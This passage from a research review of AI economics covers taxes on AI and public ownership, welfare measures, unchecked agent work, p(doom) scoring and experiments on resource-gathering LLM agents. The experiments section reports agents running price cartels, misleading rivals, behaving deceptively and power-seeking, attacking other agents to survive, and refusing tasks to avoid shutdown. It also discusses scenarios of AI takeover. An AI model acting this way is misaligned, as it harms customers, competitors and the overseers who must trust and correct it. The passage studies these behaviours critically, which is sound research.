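Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies already bill by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage surcharge on that bill. With a 10 percent tax, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the money, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

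A token tax is hard to enforce because only the AI company sees exactly how many tokens a model has used. Irwin and colleagues would require the cloud provider that runs the model to check the count from outside. If that failed, the provider would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model's inner workings. They list models that companies run on their own hardware as an unsolved problem, and in the self-investment scenario those might be most models.

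A token tax would also raise little revenue in Stage 2, because Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting business customers to avoid discouraging production. If a mining company's AI buys services from a robot maker's AI, the tax is zero. Irwin and colleagues say they set Stage 2 aside because it occurs only in the most extreme forecasts.

*Redistributive Policies* expects token taxes to fade even if people remain the customers. It argues that because software is easy to copy and chips and robots are not, hardware will become the scarce input as AI improves. Hardware owners would then receive nearly all the income, the share going to AI software would shrink towards zero, and a token tax would fall on the cheapest part of the system. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also criticises taxes based on token counts, because the number of tokens a model produces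 is a poor measure of what the output is worth. Its simulations favour a levy on the revenue from AI models, which works wherever the servers are, as long as the sale takes place in the taxing country.

Robots are easier to count, and in the same simulations a robot tax is hard to avoid because firms cannot move a physical machine abroad as easily as a software licence. A firm could still build its next factory in another country, however. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* treats the tax as a useful addition but not as the main source of revenue.

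Korinek and Lockwood object to taxing robots or computing hardware in Stage 1 because people would eventually consume what these machines make, so discouraging them makes people poorer. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) goes further, finding that in a model where human work still matters, the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax traditional capital, because AI raises the wages of manual workers relative to those of office and knowledge workers. *Redistributive Policies* reports that this advice may reverse once knowledge workers fall behind manual workers. A government that began taxing AI hardware today in anticipation of Stage 2 could therefore have the wrong policy for many years before the tax became appropriate.

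Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that taxes on robots or computing could steer inventors towards technology that complements workers, which is worth some lost output when redistribution is difficult. This benefit disappears once labour has lost most of its value, but by then the need for revenue may justify the same taxes.

Any tax on AI hardware needs a definition of AI. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) ask whether the electricity behind an ordinary search engine should count, since searches produce data that companies use to train AI. A government could avoid the question by taxing the electricity itself. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a modest tax of this kind, which appears to be the first in America tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Utilities already meter electricity, and the tax would raise revenue even from a data centre that never sells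 anything to a person, as a Stage 2 tax would need to. But companies can escape it by building their next data centre in another state or country.

### Taxes on rent

Rent is the most attractive thing to tax in either stage, because taxing it does not discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood suggest adding a tax on exceptional returns to the basic harvesting tax, at rates that could approach 100 percent if the government could identify the rent reliably. Separating rent from normal returns may not be worth the effort today, when all capital receives only about a third of income, but it would be if capital received nearly all of it.

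The textbook way to tax rent is to tax a company's cash flow, which means taking a percentage of everything it earns after deducting everything it invests. A company that earns only a normal return gains as much from the deductions as it loses in tax, so the tax falls only on rent. But a company that reinvests all its earnings has no cash flow to tax, even if half of those earnings are rent. The government collects revenue only when the owners take money out, which they never do in the self-investment scenario.

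A tax on owning land or radio spectrum does not have this problem, since the owner owes it every year regardless of profits. In Korinek's population model, a tax that took all the rent on land and gave it to people would leave them as well off as if they owned the land themselves. The tax assessor would have to value the land separately from any solar farm on it, because taxing the solar farm as well would discourage people or machines from building one.

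### Public ownership

A government could own part of AI companies instead of taxing them every year. Korinek and Lockwood like this approach partly because it works as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares yield little, but people still earn wages that the government can tax. If AI replaces most workers, wage tax revenue collapses just as the shares become valuable.

Several such plans have reached American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, as Faivre and Cen describe it, would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public fund. Senator Mark Kelly proposes that technology firms pay into a fund to support workers and infrastructure. In a policy paper, OpenAI revives an older idea from its chief executive, Sam Altman, for sharing the gains from owning AI capital. Faivre and Cen add that Congress can pass tax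 laws with a simple majority, whereas many other kinds of AI regulation would need sixty Senate votes to overcome a filibuster.

A single unexpected tax on existing wealth is, in theory, better than taxing returns every year, because nobody can avoid it by investing less. But Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical. Owners may see it as expropriation, and once a government has imposed one such tax, they will expect another and invest less. The government could avoid this problem by buying shares at the market price, which would cost much less before AI had transformed the economy than afterwards.

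A fund has to decide how much to pay out. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* calls this the only truly political choice in its analysis. Paying the proceeds to citizens reduces inequality sooner, while keeping them builds up public ownership. The harvesting model suggests that a fund could compromise by paying out a small part of its holdings each year. Suppose a fund owns a fifth of the capital and pays out 4 percent of its holdings a year, while the other owners pay no tax and consume nothing. Its thirtieth payment would be 58, a fifth of what a tax on all the capital would yield but still far more than people received at the start. By then, the fund's share of the capital would have fallen from 20 percent to about 7 percent because the other owners reinvested more.

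Universal basic capital would give the shares to individuals. *Redistributive Policies* describes this as better than a basic income in some respects, since each person's claim grows automatically with the capital and owners have less opportunity to evade or lobby. It says people must not be able to sell their shares, because ownership would soon become concentrated again.

In the self-investment scenario, the rule against selling shares creates a problem. If a company never pays a dividend, its shareholders can get money from their shares only by selling them. If they may not sell, a whole population could own the AI industry and still go hungry. Universal basic capital would therefore need to require companies to pay out a minimum amount each year. A public fund would need either the same rule or enough votes to insist on dividends.

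It also has to be clear who owes the tax. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every AI system or robot above a certain size carry a digital record naming its legal owner, who would be liable for the tax. Firms that received large public grants, contracts or computing resources would also give between 1 and 5 percent of their shares to a public fund. Nobody has tried this design, and part of it depends on calculating how much of each job's value came from the AI and how much from people, a calculation companies would have many grounds to dispute. Naming an owner is more practical, but it would help less if the owner were another AI-run company, as some versions of the Delaware plan might permit.

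Under a windfall clause, an AI company voluntarily promises in advance to share its profits if they become exceptionally large. The promise costs little when such profits seem unlikely, so companies might agree to it now and regret it later. Korinek and Lockwood classify these clauses as preparation for Stage 1. To be useful in Stage 2, a clause would have to cover reinvested profits as well as distributed ones, and a court would have to be able to enforce it even after the company had become richer than the state.

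## Welfare models: what growth without human consumption would be worth

Korinek and Lockwood judge a tax by how much it lets people consume over time. Governments and investors more often judge an economy by its output, measured as gross domestic product (GDP). In the self-investment scenario, GDP could grow rapidly while people consumed no more than before, so judging such an economy requires an account of who benefits from its output and by how much.

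### What GDP would record

Statisticians would treat most of an AI company's spending like any other firm's, counting electricity as intermediate use and chips as investment. They also count most software and research as investment, including what a company makes for its own use, which they value at cost. A group of companies that spent all their income on chips, power and better models could therefore add a great deal to GDP without selling anything to households.

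An AI system's private projects would be harder to classify. Suppose an AI-run company spends 5 on electricity for calculations that interest nobody else. If it books the electricity as a running cost, the power company adds 5 to GDP and the AI company subtracts 5, so the total stays the same. If it books the calculations as research, GDP is 5 higher, although people are no better off in either case.

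Growth rates could be very misleading. To calculate growth, statisticians weight each category by its share of spending. If machines and data centres make up 90 percent of output and grow by 25 percent in a year, GDP grows by about 21.5 percent even if consumption falls by 10 percent. Better chips raise the figure further, because a chip that does twice the work counts as more investment even if its price stays the same.

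GDP also includes spending that replaces worn-out equipment, which net domestic product subtracts. If GDP is 100 and 50 of the 90 that goes into machines only replaces worn-out chips, net domestic product is 50. Net domestic product better measures what the economy has gained, but people still receive only 10.

Neither measure distinguishes deferred consumption from diverted resources, and in von Neumann's economy growth is fastest when people consume nothing. The simplest remedy is to track final consumption per person, preferably for a typical person, because a few very rich people can raise the average. This measure would understate the prospects of a country that was only deferring consumption, but it would show whether people were benefiting yet.

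Consumption can also be a misleading measure of welfare. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that the price of an abundant digital good can fall almost to zero even when its benefit is immense. A free AI doctor would add almost nothing to measured consumption, while an AI companion that created a craving and then charged to satisfy it would add the full amount it charged. Ruan proposes valuing economic activity by what it adds to people's lasting ability to live well. Some of the standards would be minimums, so more entertainment could not make up for dangerously poor health.

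This is closer to what people care about, but Ruan deliberately offers no formula, and citizens would disagree about where to set the minimums. Consumption per person is cruder, but it is available now and would be enough to detect an economy that put 90 percent of its output into machines.

### Agent work that nobody checks

People could also lose out in an economy whose owners fully intend AI to serve them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that once AI agents can do most tasks cheaply, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to check the results. In their model, the cost of checking a task is

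wage × time until a mistake would show ÷ experience of the checker

Finding out whether work was done well can take seconds, as when a programmer tests whether a program runs, or ten years, as when an investor backs a new company. More computing power makes the work of AI agents cheaper but does little to speed up people. Firms will therefore be tempted to give agents tasks that are too expensive to check.

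Some of this unchecked work will do something other than what people wanted. Catalini and colleagues define the loss as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of agent work, s is the share that people can affordably check, and τ is alignment on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose agent work is 100. If people check 60 percent of it and alignment is 0.8, the loss is 0.2 × 0.4 × 100, or 8. If they check only 20 percent and alignment is 0.5, the loss is 0.5 × 0.8 × 100, or 40.

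Growth alone can greatly increase the loss. If agent work doubles to 200 and people can still check only 60 units of it, the loss rises from 8 to 28, even though the agents are as well aligned as before.

The lost work uses electricity and computing power, so Catalini and colleagues subtract it from the output available for consumption and investment. Suppose output is 100 units, people consume 60, and 10 units of capital wear out. If 8 units are lost, the capital stock grows by 22. If 40 are lost, it shrinks by 10, and people can stop the decline only by consuming less.

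This would not show up in official statistics at first. An AI tutor might raise students' satisfaction by giving them the answers, and the fees would count as final consumption even if the students learned little. Software with a hidden security flaw would count as investment at its full price. Catalini and colleagues call such work "counterfeit utility" and say GDP booms while it spreads. Their production formula doesn't quite match this description, because only checked work adds to output in it. The account makes sense if measured output includes the faulty work and true output excludes it, but they use the same symbol for both.

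Alignment in their model needs constant upkeep. It settles at

T ÷ (T + η × G)

where T is the human time that goes into steering and checking agents, η is how easily agents drift from what people want, and G is the gap between the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and the share that people can affordably check. With η at 1 and a gap of 0.4, alignment settles at 0.2 if T is 0.1, and at about 0.56 if T is 0.5.

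The supply of good human checkers may shrink at the same time. People learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work, which agents take over first. Experts who correct agents also produce the training data that helps replace them. Using AI to check AI may not solve this, because a checker built like the agent it checks is likely to miss the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues propose training people in simulations, building better monitoring tools, and making firms liable for the damage their agents do.

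### When another agent takes more than it gives

The model implies a level of alignment below which adding agents makes the economy poorer:

threshold = 1 − v × s ÷ (1 − s)

where v is what one more unit of checked work adds to output. Suppose v is 0.5. If people check 60 percent of agent work, the threshold is 0.25, so agents with an alignment of 0.8 are well worth having. If people check only 20 percent, the threshold rises to 0.875. An extra unit of agent work then adds 0.1 to output, and at an alignment of 0.5 it uses up 0.4.

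A firm might deploy the agent anyway. If it bears only a tenth of the loss, or 0.04, its net gain is 0.06, while everyone else bears the other 0.36. This resembles the trap that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, in which each firm bears only part of the lost sales that its layoffs cause. Liability would help by shifting more of the loss to the firm that makes the decision.

None of these quantities comes from data. Nobody has measured the alignment of a whole economy on a scale from 0 to 1, or the share of agent work that people can affordably check. Catalini and colleagues also assume that each unit of lost agent work uses up one unit of output. Their threshold leaves out capital's share of output, which their production formula includes, so it overstates what agents add.

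The model also assumes that unchecked work has no value, which probably makes agents look worse than they are. In the case where people check 60 percent, 32 of the 100 units do what people wanted but count for nothing because nobody checked them. Real firms benefit from a lot of unchecked work. The model gives a good reason to expect checking to matter more as agents multiply, but the threshold depends too heavily on these assumptions to guide an actual decision.

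Better checking would also leave much of the self-investment scenario unchanged. If satisfied owners told perfectly aligned agents to build more data centres and inspected every one, the loss in this model would be zero, even if people received only 10 of every 100 units of output.

### Scoring the future after an AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare whole futures instead of single years in *The Economics of p(doom)*. "P(doom)" is an informal term for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. They assume that transformative AI brings explosive growth only if it also takes over the important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Human welfare then depends on the AI's goals and on whether those goals can change as people learn more.

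Growiec and Prettner score a future by adding up the utility, or satisfaction, that a representative person gets from consumption each year. Later years count for less, and years after extinction count for nothing.

| After the takeover | Example | How it scores |
|---|---|---|
| The AI aims at human welfare and accepts correction | Consumption grows by 30 percent a year | Utility in every future year counts |
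| The AI makes something people don't want | Paperclips | Zero, because people die at once |
| Its idea of welfare leaves out something vital | Fresh water | The sum stops when people can no longer live |
| Its idea of welfare includes something deadly | A new addictive drug | The sum stops when the AI produces it |
| It ignores the side effects of growth | Pollution | Each year counts in proportion to the chance that people are still alive |
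| It stops working | A faulty change to its own software | Depends on whether people can rebuild |

The second row is closest to the self-investment scenario. The AI's economy may grow as fast as the one in the first row, but it scores zero because the AI spends nothing on people. People fare better in versions of the scenario where they keep some land or receive some tax revenue.

Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk of immediate extinction the representative person would accept in exchange for faster growth. In their main comparison, transformative AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, and each year counts for about 3 percent less than the year before. The answer depends almost entirely on how utility rises with consumption.

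In one version, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, as in the basic model of the harvesting tax. Utility then has no upper limit, and the person would accept a risk of about 45 percent. The other version is

utility = 1 − 1 ÷ C

where C is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence. Going from 2 to 4 raises utility from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 100 to 200 raises it only from 0.99 to 0.995, and no amount of wealth can lift it above 1. Here the person would accept a risk of only about 1 in 100,000.

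The two versions also differ if extinction is certain but comes later. With unlimited utility, 42 years of rapid growth would justify the bargain, but with limited utility, extinction would have to be at least 379 years away. If the danger instead rose gradually with consumption, the person with limited utility would never accept the bargain.

Growiec and Prettner consider limited utility more realistic. Many of the extinction risk estimates they cite are far above 1 in 100,000, so they conclude that the representative person would often refuse to develop transformative AI.

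The acceptable risk of 1 in 100,000 depends heavily on where consumption starts. Growiec and Prettner's published results imply a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence, which would match an income in dollars only if a person could survive on one dollar a year. The representative person therefore already has 99.998 percent of the highest possible utility, and growth can add almost nothing. If consumption started at 50 times subsistence, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 1 percent. Refusing AI would still be right at many of the risk estimates they cite, but AI would no longer have to be almost perfectly safe to be worth accepting.

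Growiec and Prettner do not score a future in which people survive and consume exactly what they do now while the machine economy grows around them. Their formulas can still be used to value it, with their starting consumption and the best future set at 100:

| Future | Unlimited utility | Limited utility |
|---|---|---|
| Human consumption grows by 30 percent a year | 100 | 100 |
| No takeover, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year | 55 | 99.999 |
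| Self-investment, human consumption stays the same | 52 | 99.998 |
| Immediate extinction | 0 | 0 |

The growth of the machine economy adds nothing to the values in the third row. With unlimited utility, people miss almost half of what AI could have given them but end up only slightly worse off than without a takeover. With limited utility, the missed consumption hardly matters, and welfare depends almost entirely on survival. If people started out poorer, the gaps in the last column would be wider, because they would have more to gain from growth.

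The case for spending on safety depends less on these choices. Even with unlimited utility, the representative person would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30 percent growth consumption would return to its original level in about seven years. But people in a real economy might not survive those first years on an eighth of what they consume now.

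### Whose welfare counts

These scores count only people, but it is still difficult to choose how to combine their welfare. Growiec and Prettner point out that an AI that maximised total human welfare might create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. An AI that maximised average welfare might prefer a small population, and could keep it small by birth control or by killing people.

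The harvesting tax and the scores above both give AI's own welfare no weight. Catalini and colleagues include a weight explicitly, and define each year's total welfare as

U(C) + λ × V(X)

where U(C) is what people gain from their consumption, V(X) is what AI systems gain from the resources lost to people, and λ is the moral weight of AI, from 0 to 1.

Suppose 80 units are left after investment. With the smaller loss from the earlier example, people consume 72 and AI systems consume 8. With the larger loss, people and AI systems consume 40 each. Assume that every doubling of consumption is worth the same, both to people and to AI systems.

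If AI has no moral weight, the first division is better, because the resources AI takes benefit nobody. Catalini and colleagues call this the parasite view. If AI has full weight, the second division is better, because AI's share rises fivefold while people's share falls by less than half. The two are equally good at a weight of about 0.37. Even a partial moral weight could therefore justify giving AI much more, if AI systems benefited from resources as people do.

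Counting AI's welfare as much as a person's leads to what Catalini and colleagues call the successor view, which regards AI as humanity's evolutionary descendant. On this view, resources that pass to AI are an inheritance, and human consumption could fall to zero without making the future worse if AI gained enough. This would reverse some of Growiec and Prettner's scores. Their paperclip-making AI maximises the same formula as their ideal AI, with paperclips in place of human consumption. If its satisfaction counted as much as a person's, the future in which everyone dies could score as highly as the best one.

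The successor view should be taken seriously. Parents are usually glad to leave what they have to children who will outlive them. If AI systems could enjoy their lives and suffer as people do, being made of silicon would be a poor reason to ignore them. Someone who cares about welfare wherever it occurs can't dismiss a flourishing AI civilisation just because it has no humans.

But people normally pass on an inheritance when they no longer need it, whereas this one could leave living people without food or land. The transfer might also be impossible to reverse. If the AI systems turned out to feel nothing, people would have made this sacrifice without benefiting anyone.

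Catalini and colleagues' formula also wrongly treats resources that people lose as if AI systems had consumed them. A hidden flaw in a program wastes electricity, but nothing suggests that the agent that wrote it is better off. An agent that serves people faithfully might have a welfare of its own, but V(X) leaves out its work. Defending the successor view would require evidence about what is good or bad for an AI system, which figures for resource use can't provide.

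The number of AI systems could matter as much as the weight of each. In the example from Korinek's population model, the largest human population is 149 units, alongside 650 machines, while an economy without people supports 2,170 machines. If all of these lives are worth living and only total welfare matters, the economy without people is better once a machine counts for more than about a tenth of a unit of people. But it isn't obvious what counts as one machine, because a data centre running a million copies of a program might contain a million minds, one mind or none.

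Ruan counts only human and planetary welfare for now, but would revise this if credible evidence of AI sentience appeared. That seems a reasonable default while the evidence is weak, partly because people who keep control could give AI systems' welfare more weight later. The risk is that a society living off AI labour would have a strong motive to dismiss such evidence.

Catalini and colleagues suggest that people might avoid the choice by enhancing their own abilities enough to keep up with AI. They add that humans and AI systems might then come to share an understanding of the world and want similar things, but concede that a shared understanding of physics doesn't guarantee shared aims. Enhancement could help people defend their interests, but it would not settle how much AI's interests should count.

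### Markets in which AI systems choose

The first welfare theorem states that, under certain conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Suppose another arrangement helped one person and harmed nobody. At market prices, it would have to cost more in total than what people buy now, or they would already have chosen it. But the economy has no spare resources to pay for it.

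Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks whether this argument survives when AI systems do some of the choosing. The usual theorem assumes that the person who chooses is also the one who benefits, and that everything non-human is a tool. Perrier sorts AI systems into four categories:

- A tool makes no choices of its own and has no welfare.
- A delegate chooses for someone else, and its own welfare doesn't count.
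- An agent counts because it directs its own economic life, although others may dispute whether it should.
- A welfare subject counts because it can be better or worse off, for example because it is conscious.

These categories separate power from moral status. An AI could run much of the economy as a delegate without having any welfare, while a conscious AI might have no power.

Perrier proves that the theorem still holds under a longer list of conditions. Before trading begins, somebody must settle which AI systems count. Prices, legal rights or public rules must cover everything that affects welfare, including people's freedom to make their own choices. Buyers must be able to verify what they are getting, and no company can be large enough to set prices. If every AI is a tool and buyers have full information, the result is the ordinary theorem.

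Delegates must choose what their owners would have chosen, or something must correct the difference. Perrier shows that the damage from an uncorrected delegate is limited if its errors are limited. Suppose a shopping agent's rating of any purchase is never more than 3 points from its true value to the owner. The agent might overrate a bad purchase by 3 and underrate the best one by 3, so the owner can lose at most 6 points. This limit is useful only if somebody can measure the errors on the same scale as the owner's welfare, which is hard.

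Two other failures are harder to limit to a single purchase. An AI company might change what people want and then sell it to them, so their willingness to buy would no longer be good evidence that they benefit. AI could also forge certificates so convincingly that genuine and fraudulent goods sell at the same price. Perrier would correct such problems with taxes, liability or regulation.

The ordinary theorem already assumes that everyone whose welfare counts always wants a little more of something they can buy. This condition matters a great deal for the self-investment scenario, because owners who have enough violate it. If an owner has 90 units he has no use for, giving 5 of them to hungry people would help them and harm nobody. This transfer may not happen in a market, because the hungry have nothing to offer him.

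Owners who enjoy watching their holdings grow meet the condition. An economy that put nine-tenths of its output into machines to satisfy them could therefore be efficient even if everyone else was poor. The theorem rules out certain kinds of waste, but not an unfair division of output.

Perrier's conditions are so demanding that no real economy meets them, and today's economies don't fully meet the ordinary conditions either. When a condition fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The theorem is therefore most useful as a list of conditions whose failure could make the market inefficient.

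Even the guarantee holds only for a given choice of which AI systems count as welfare subjects. For example, switching off a data centre to heat homes may help people and harm nobody if AI systems are tools, but it harms the systems running there if they are welfare subjects. The theorem gives no way to decide which description is right.

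## Experiments: do AI agents gather resources for themselves?

The argument from AI goals predicts that capable agents will gather resources whatever they are trying to do. Researchers have begun to test this with agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An agent in such a test might gather resources for any of three reasons:

- **Assigned task:** somebody gave it a job that takes resources, such as running a shop at a profit.
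- **Staying in operation:** the environment shuts down agents that run out, so an agent has to keep earning in order to keep acting.
- **Accumulation without a purpose:** it gathers more although nobody set it a task and nothing happens if it stops.

Any of these could contribute to the self-investment scenario, but the remedies differ. Owners can change a task, and designers can change the rules of an environment, but a tendency to accumulate without a purpose would come with the model wherever anyone used it.

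### Six agents that had to earn their energy

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) built small simulated worlds, each with six agents that ran either all on GPT models or all on DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It used 3 units a day to keep running and 0.08 each time it called the underlying model, and it dropped out permanently when its energy reached zero. New energy came only from solving cybersecurity puzzles. There were three each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program checked the answers. Agents could also send messages, hold elections and give each other energy. Zhang and Shang instructed them to survive but suggested no economic or social strategy.

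In the 12 main worlds, which lasted up to 25 days, agents transferred energy 86 times. Of these transfers, 34 went to agents that had too little energy to cover the next day's charge, and 30 of those recipients were still running after that charge. Agents also made loans and offered each other work in return for votes. One candidate promised a supporter first pick of the puzzles, won the election, gave the work to others and later admitted to the supporter that it had broken its promise.

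Zhang and Shang also ran one world without any puzzles. Its agents exchanged 83 messages and chose leaders but never gave each other energy. Zhang and Shang conclude from this that trade needed production. But these agents dropped out because they hit a separate limit on model calls, while they still had energy. A gift of energy would not have saved any of them, which weakens the comparison.

In half of the main worlds, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles, and in the rest the system handed them out at random. Inequality in work and energy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.085 higher where leaders decided, and leaders gave themselves more of the work. The result only just met the standard that Zhang and Shang had set in advance. But leaders also shortened the longest spell that any agent went without work.

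Twelve more worlds varied the conditions, four at a time:

- Deleting the instruction to survive barely changed how often agents rescued each other.
- Replacing political words such as "leader" with neutral symbols did not stop agents from competing for the position.
- Making energy symbolic, so that running out had no effect, cut transfers from 41 to 1. Promises of work rose from 9 to 36.

These results suggest that agents shared energy to stay in operation, since the rules removed any agent that ran out, and that they did so whether or not the prompt mentioned survival. But the numbers are small, and the two model families behaved differently. Almost all of the fall in transfers came from two GPT worlds, and all of the rise in promises came from two DeepSeek worlds. Loans fell from 12 to 1 or fewer in all three variations, but this may only mean that the comparison worlds had unusually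 many.

Agents kept competing for puzzles even when energy was symbolic, but they were still instructed to survive because each variation changed only one thing. Testing whether agents accumulate resources without a purpose would require removing both the instruction and the penalty in the same variation. The worlds also offered nothing to invest in, since agents could not use energy to get a better model or another agent.

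### Scarce food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, let AI agents reproduce. They adapted Sugarscape, a computer model from the 1990s in which simple creatures compete for food on a grid. Their agents ran on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An agent uses 2 units of energy to take a step and 1 to stand still, and it gains 50 from a patch of food. It can also use 150 units to produce an offspring, and it dies if its energy falls below zero. In most tests, the researchers told the agents these rules but gave them no goal.

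When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced until their population was growing exponentially. This is the simplest form of self-investment in any of these experiments, because the agents turned a surplus into more agents. But reproduction was one of only six available actions, so agents that chose at random would also have reproduced sometimes. Masumori and Ikegami compared their agents' movement with random movement, but made no such comparison for reproduction.

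Another test capped the population at 60. Once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. More energy would have been of little use to either group, so this test comes closer than most to detecting accumulation without a purpose. The GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped seeking more energy, and the GPT-4o agents' exploring does not by itself show that they were hoarding it.

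The harshest test put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 percent of trials and the two Gemini models in 50 percent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 percent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

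Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. They interpret GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. The opposite reading is at least as plausible, since an instinct should not disappear because the prompt calls the situation a game. The percentages are consistent with as few as six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If the added sentence had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

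In a last test, agents did have a task: to fetch treasure within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe. When the route crossed poison that would kill the agent, GPT-4o and three other models complied in only a third of trials, while three of the larger models still complied every time. Turning back might show that an agent values its own survival above the task, or it might be a sensible way to treat the task, because a dead agent cannot fetch treasure.

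### Survival stories in the training data

Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up this behaviour by learning to predict human writing, which is full of people and animals struggling to stay alive. In the prompt, they told each agent that it could die, listed its parent and descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". A model given this prompt may simply be continuing a survival story. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour when they tried milder wording than "attack and kill", but they changed only that phrase, so the prompt still resembled the opening of a survival story.

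Zhang and Shang deleted the survival instruction, which is a better check but has the same limit. The agents could still see their energy running down, and changing a prompt doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

If the agents are role-playing, their behaviour could still do harm. An agent that plays a ruthless trader spends real money if it has access to a real bank account. Role-play would also make the behaviour harder to predict, because a different story could produce a different character. An experiment with one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what the same model would do with another.

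### Shops and vending machines

In business experiments, the agent's task is to make money. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Early models were erratic. In one run, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to stock its machine, wrote to executives who did not exist and announced that the business was closing. It then complained that it was still being charged fees. This was mostly confusion, but an agent with a strong tendency to stay in operation would probably not have tried to close its business.

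Andon Labs, the AI testing company run by Backlund and Petersson, has a newer benchmark, *Vending-Bench 2*, which starts each agent with $500 and lasts a simulated year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the table with an average final balance of about $15,500, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. Seven months earlier, the leader was Claude Opus 4.6 with just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

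In a version of the experiment where several agents compete at one location, Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and deliberately sent rivals to expensive suppliers, Futurism reports. But its instructions told it to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, and Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model worked out that it was in a simulation. An agent may behave differently if it believes its customers and rivals are real.

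The behaviour also varies between models given the same task. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview as deceptive and power-seeking in pursuit of a high balance. Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels and otherwise behaved much better, but it earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8's successor behaved worse, and attributes such conduct to rewards during training. If honest agents reliably earned less, competition between firms would favour dishonest ones. Opus 4.8's result is weak evidence that honest agents earn less, because it is only one model and may have run the business less well for other reasons.

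In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a real shop as an AI agent in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic prompted it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Despite this incentive to keep its money, Claude let staff talk it into discounts and sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and better tools and added an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Weeks with a loss became rare. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the manager still approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic thinks forcing the agent to check prices and delivery times helped more than the manager did. The system bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish when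 Anthropic lent it to journalists at the Wall Street Journal.

Anthropic suspects that many of these failures came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The result counts against the idea that any capable agent will gather resources, because training outweighed both an instruction to make money and a threat of bankruptcy. The Vending-Bench results suggest that later training can have the opposite effect.

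### What each experiment can detect

| Experiment | What the agents were told | Assigned task | Staying in operation | Accumulation without a purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-agent worlds (Zhang and Shang) | To survive, except in four worlds | Partly | Yes | No |
| Scarce food (Masumori and Ikegami) | The rules, plus a task in the treasure test | Treasure test only | Yes | Weakly |
| Vending-Bench 2 (Andon Labs) | To maximise the bank balance | Yes | Not separately | No |
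| Project Vend (Anthropic) | To make a profit and avoid bankruptcy | Yes | Not separately | No |

Anthropic's *Project Deal* has the same limit. It showed that Claude agents could buy and sell real goods without asking employees to approve each sale, but the agents were trading for those employees rather than for themselves.

A clean test would give an agent a way to gather resources, an equally easy way to do something else, no task, and no penalty for stopping. None of these experiments met all four conditions. Safety researchers also test whether models can copy themselves to other computers, but passing such a test does not show that a model would copy itself unasked.

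Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, distinguish agents built to help people from agents built to ensure their own survival. They expect the second kind to remain uncommon because it is risky and has little economic use. That is a reasonable guess about what people will want to build, but the difference may matter less in practice, because an agent that helps its owner by maximising a bank balance also has to stay in business and gather money.

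### Paying for their own computing

An AI economy could grow from its own earnings only if its agents at least covered their running costs. In Zhang and Shang's main worlds, the agents earned 944 units of energy, about a quarter of their costs, which came to about 3,840 at the stated prices. On average they lasted 11 of the 25 days. The available puzzles were worth 70 units a day, more than twice the cost of running six agents, but the agents solved only 62 puzzles in all. Since the researchers chose the prices, these results reflect the puzzles' difficulty more than what real agents could earn.

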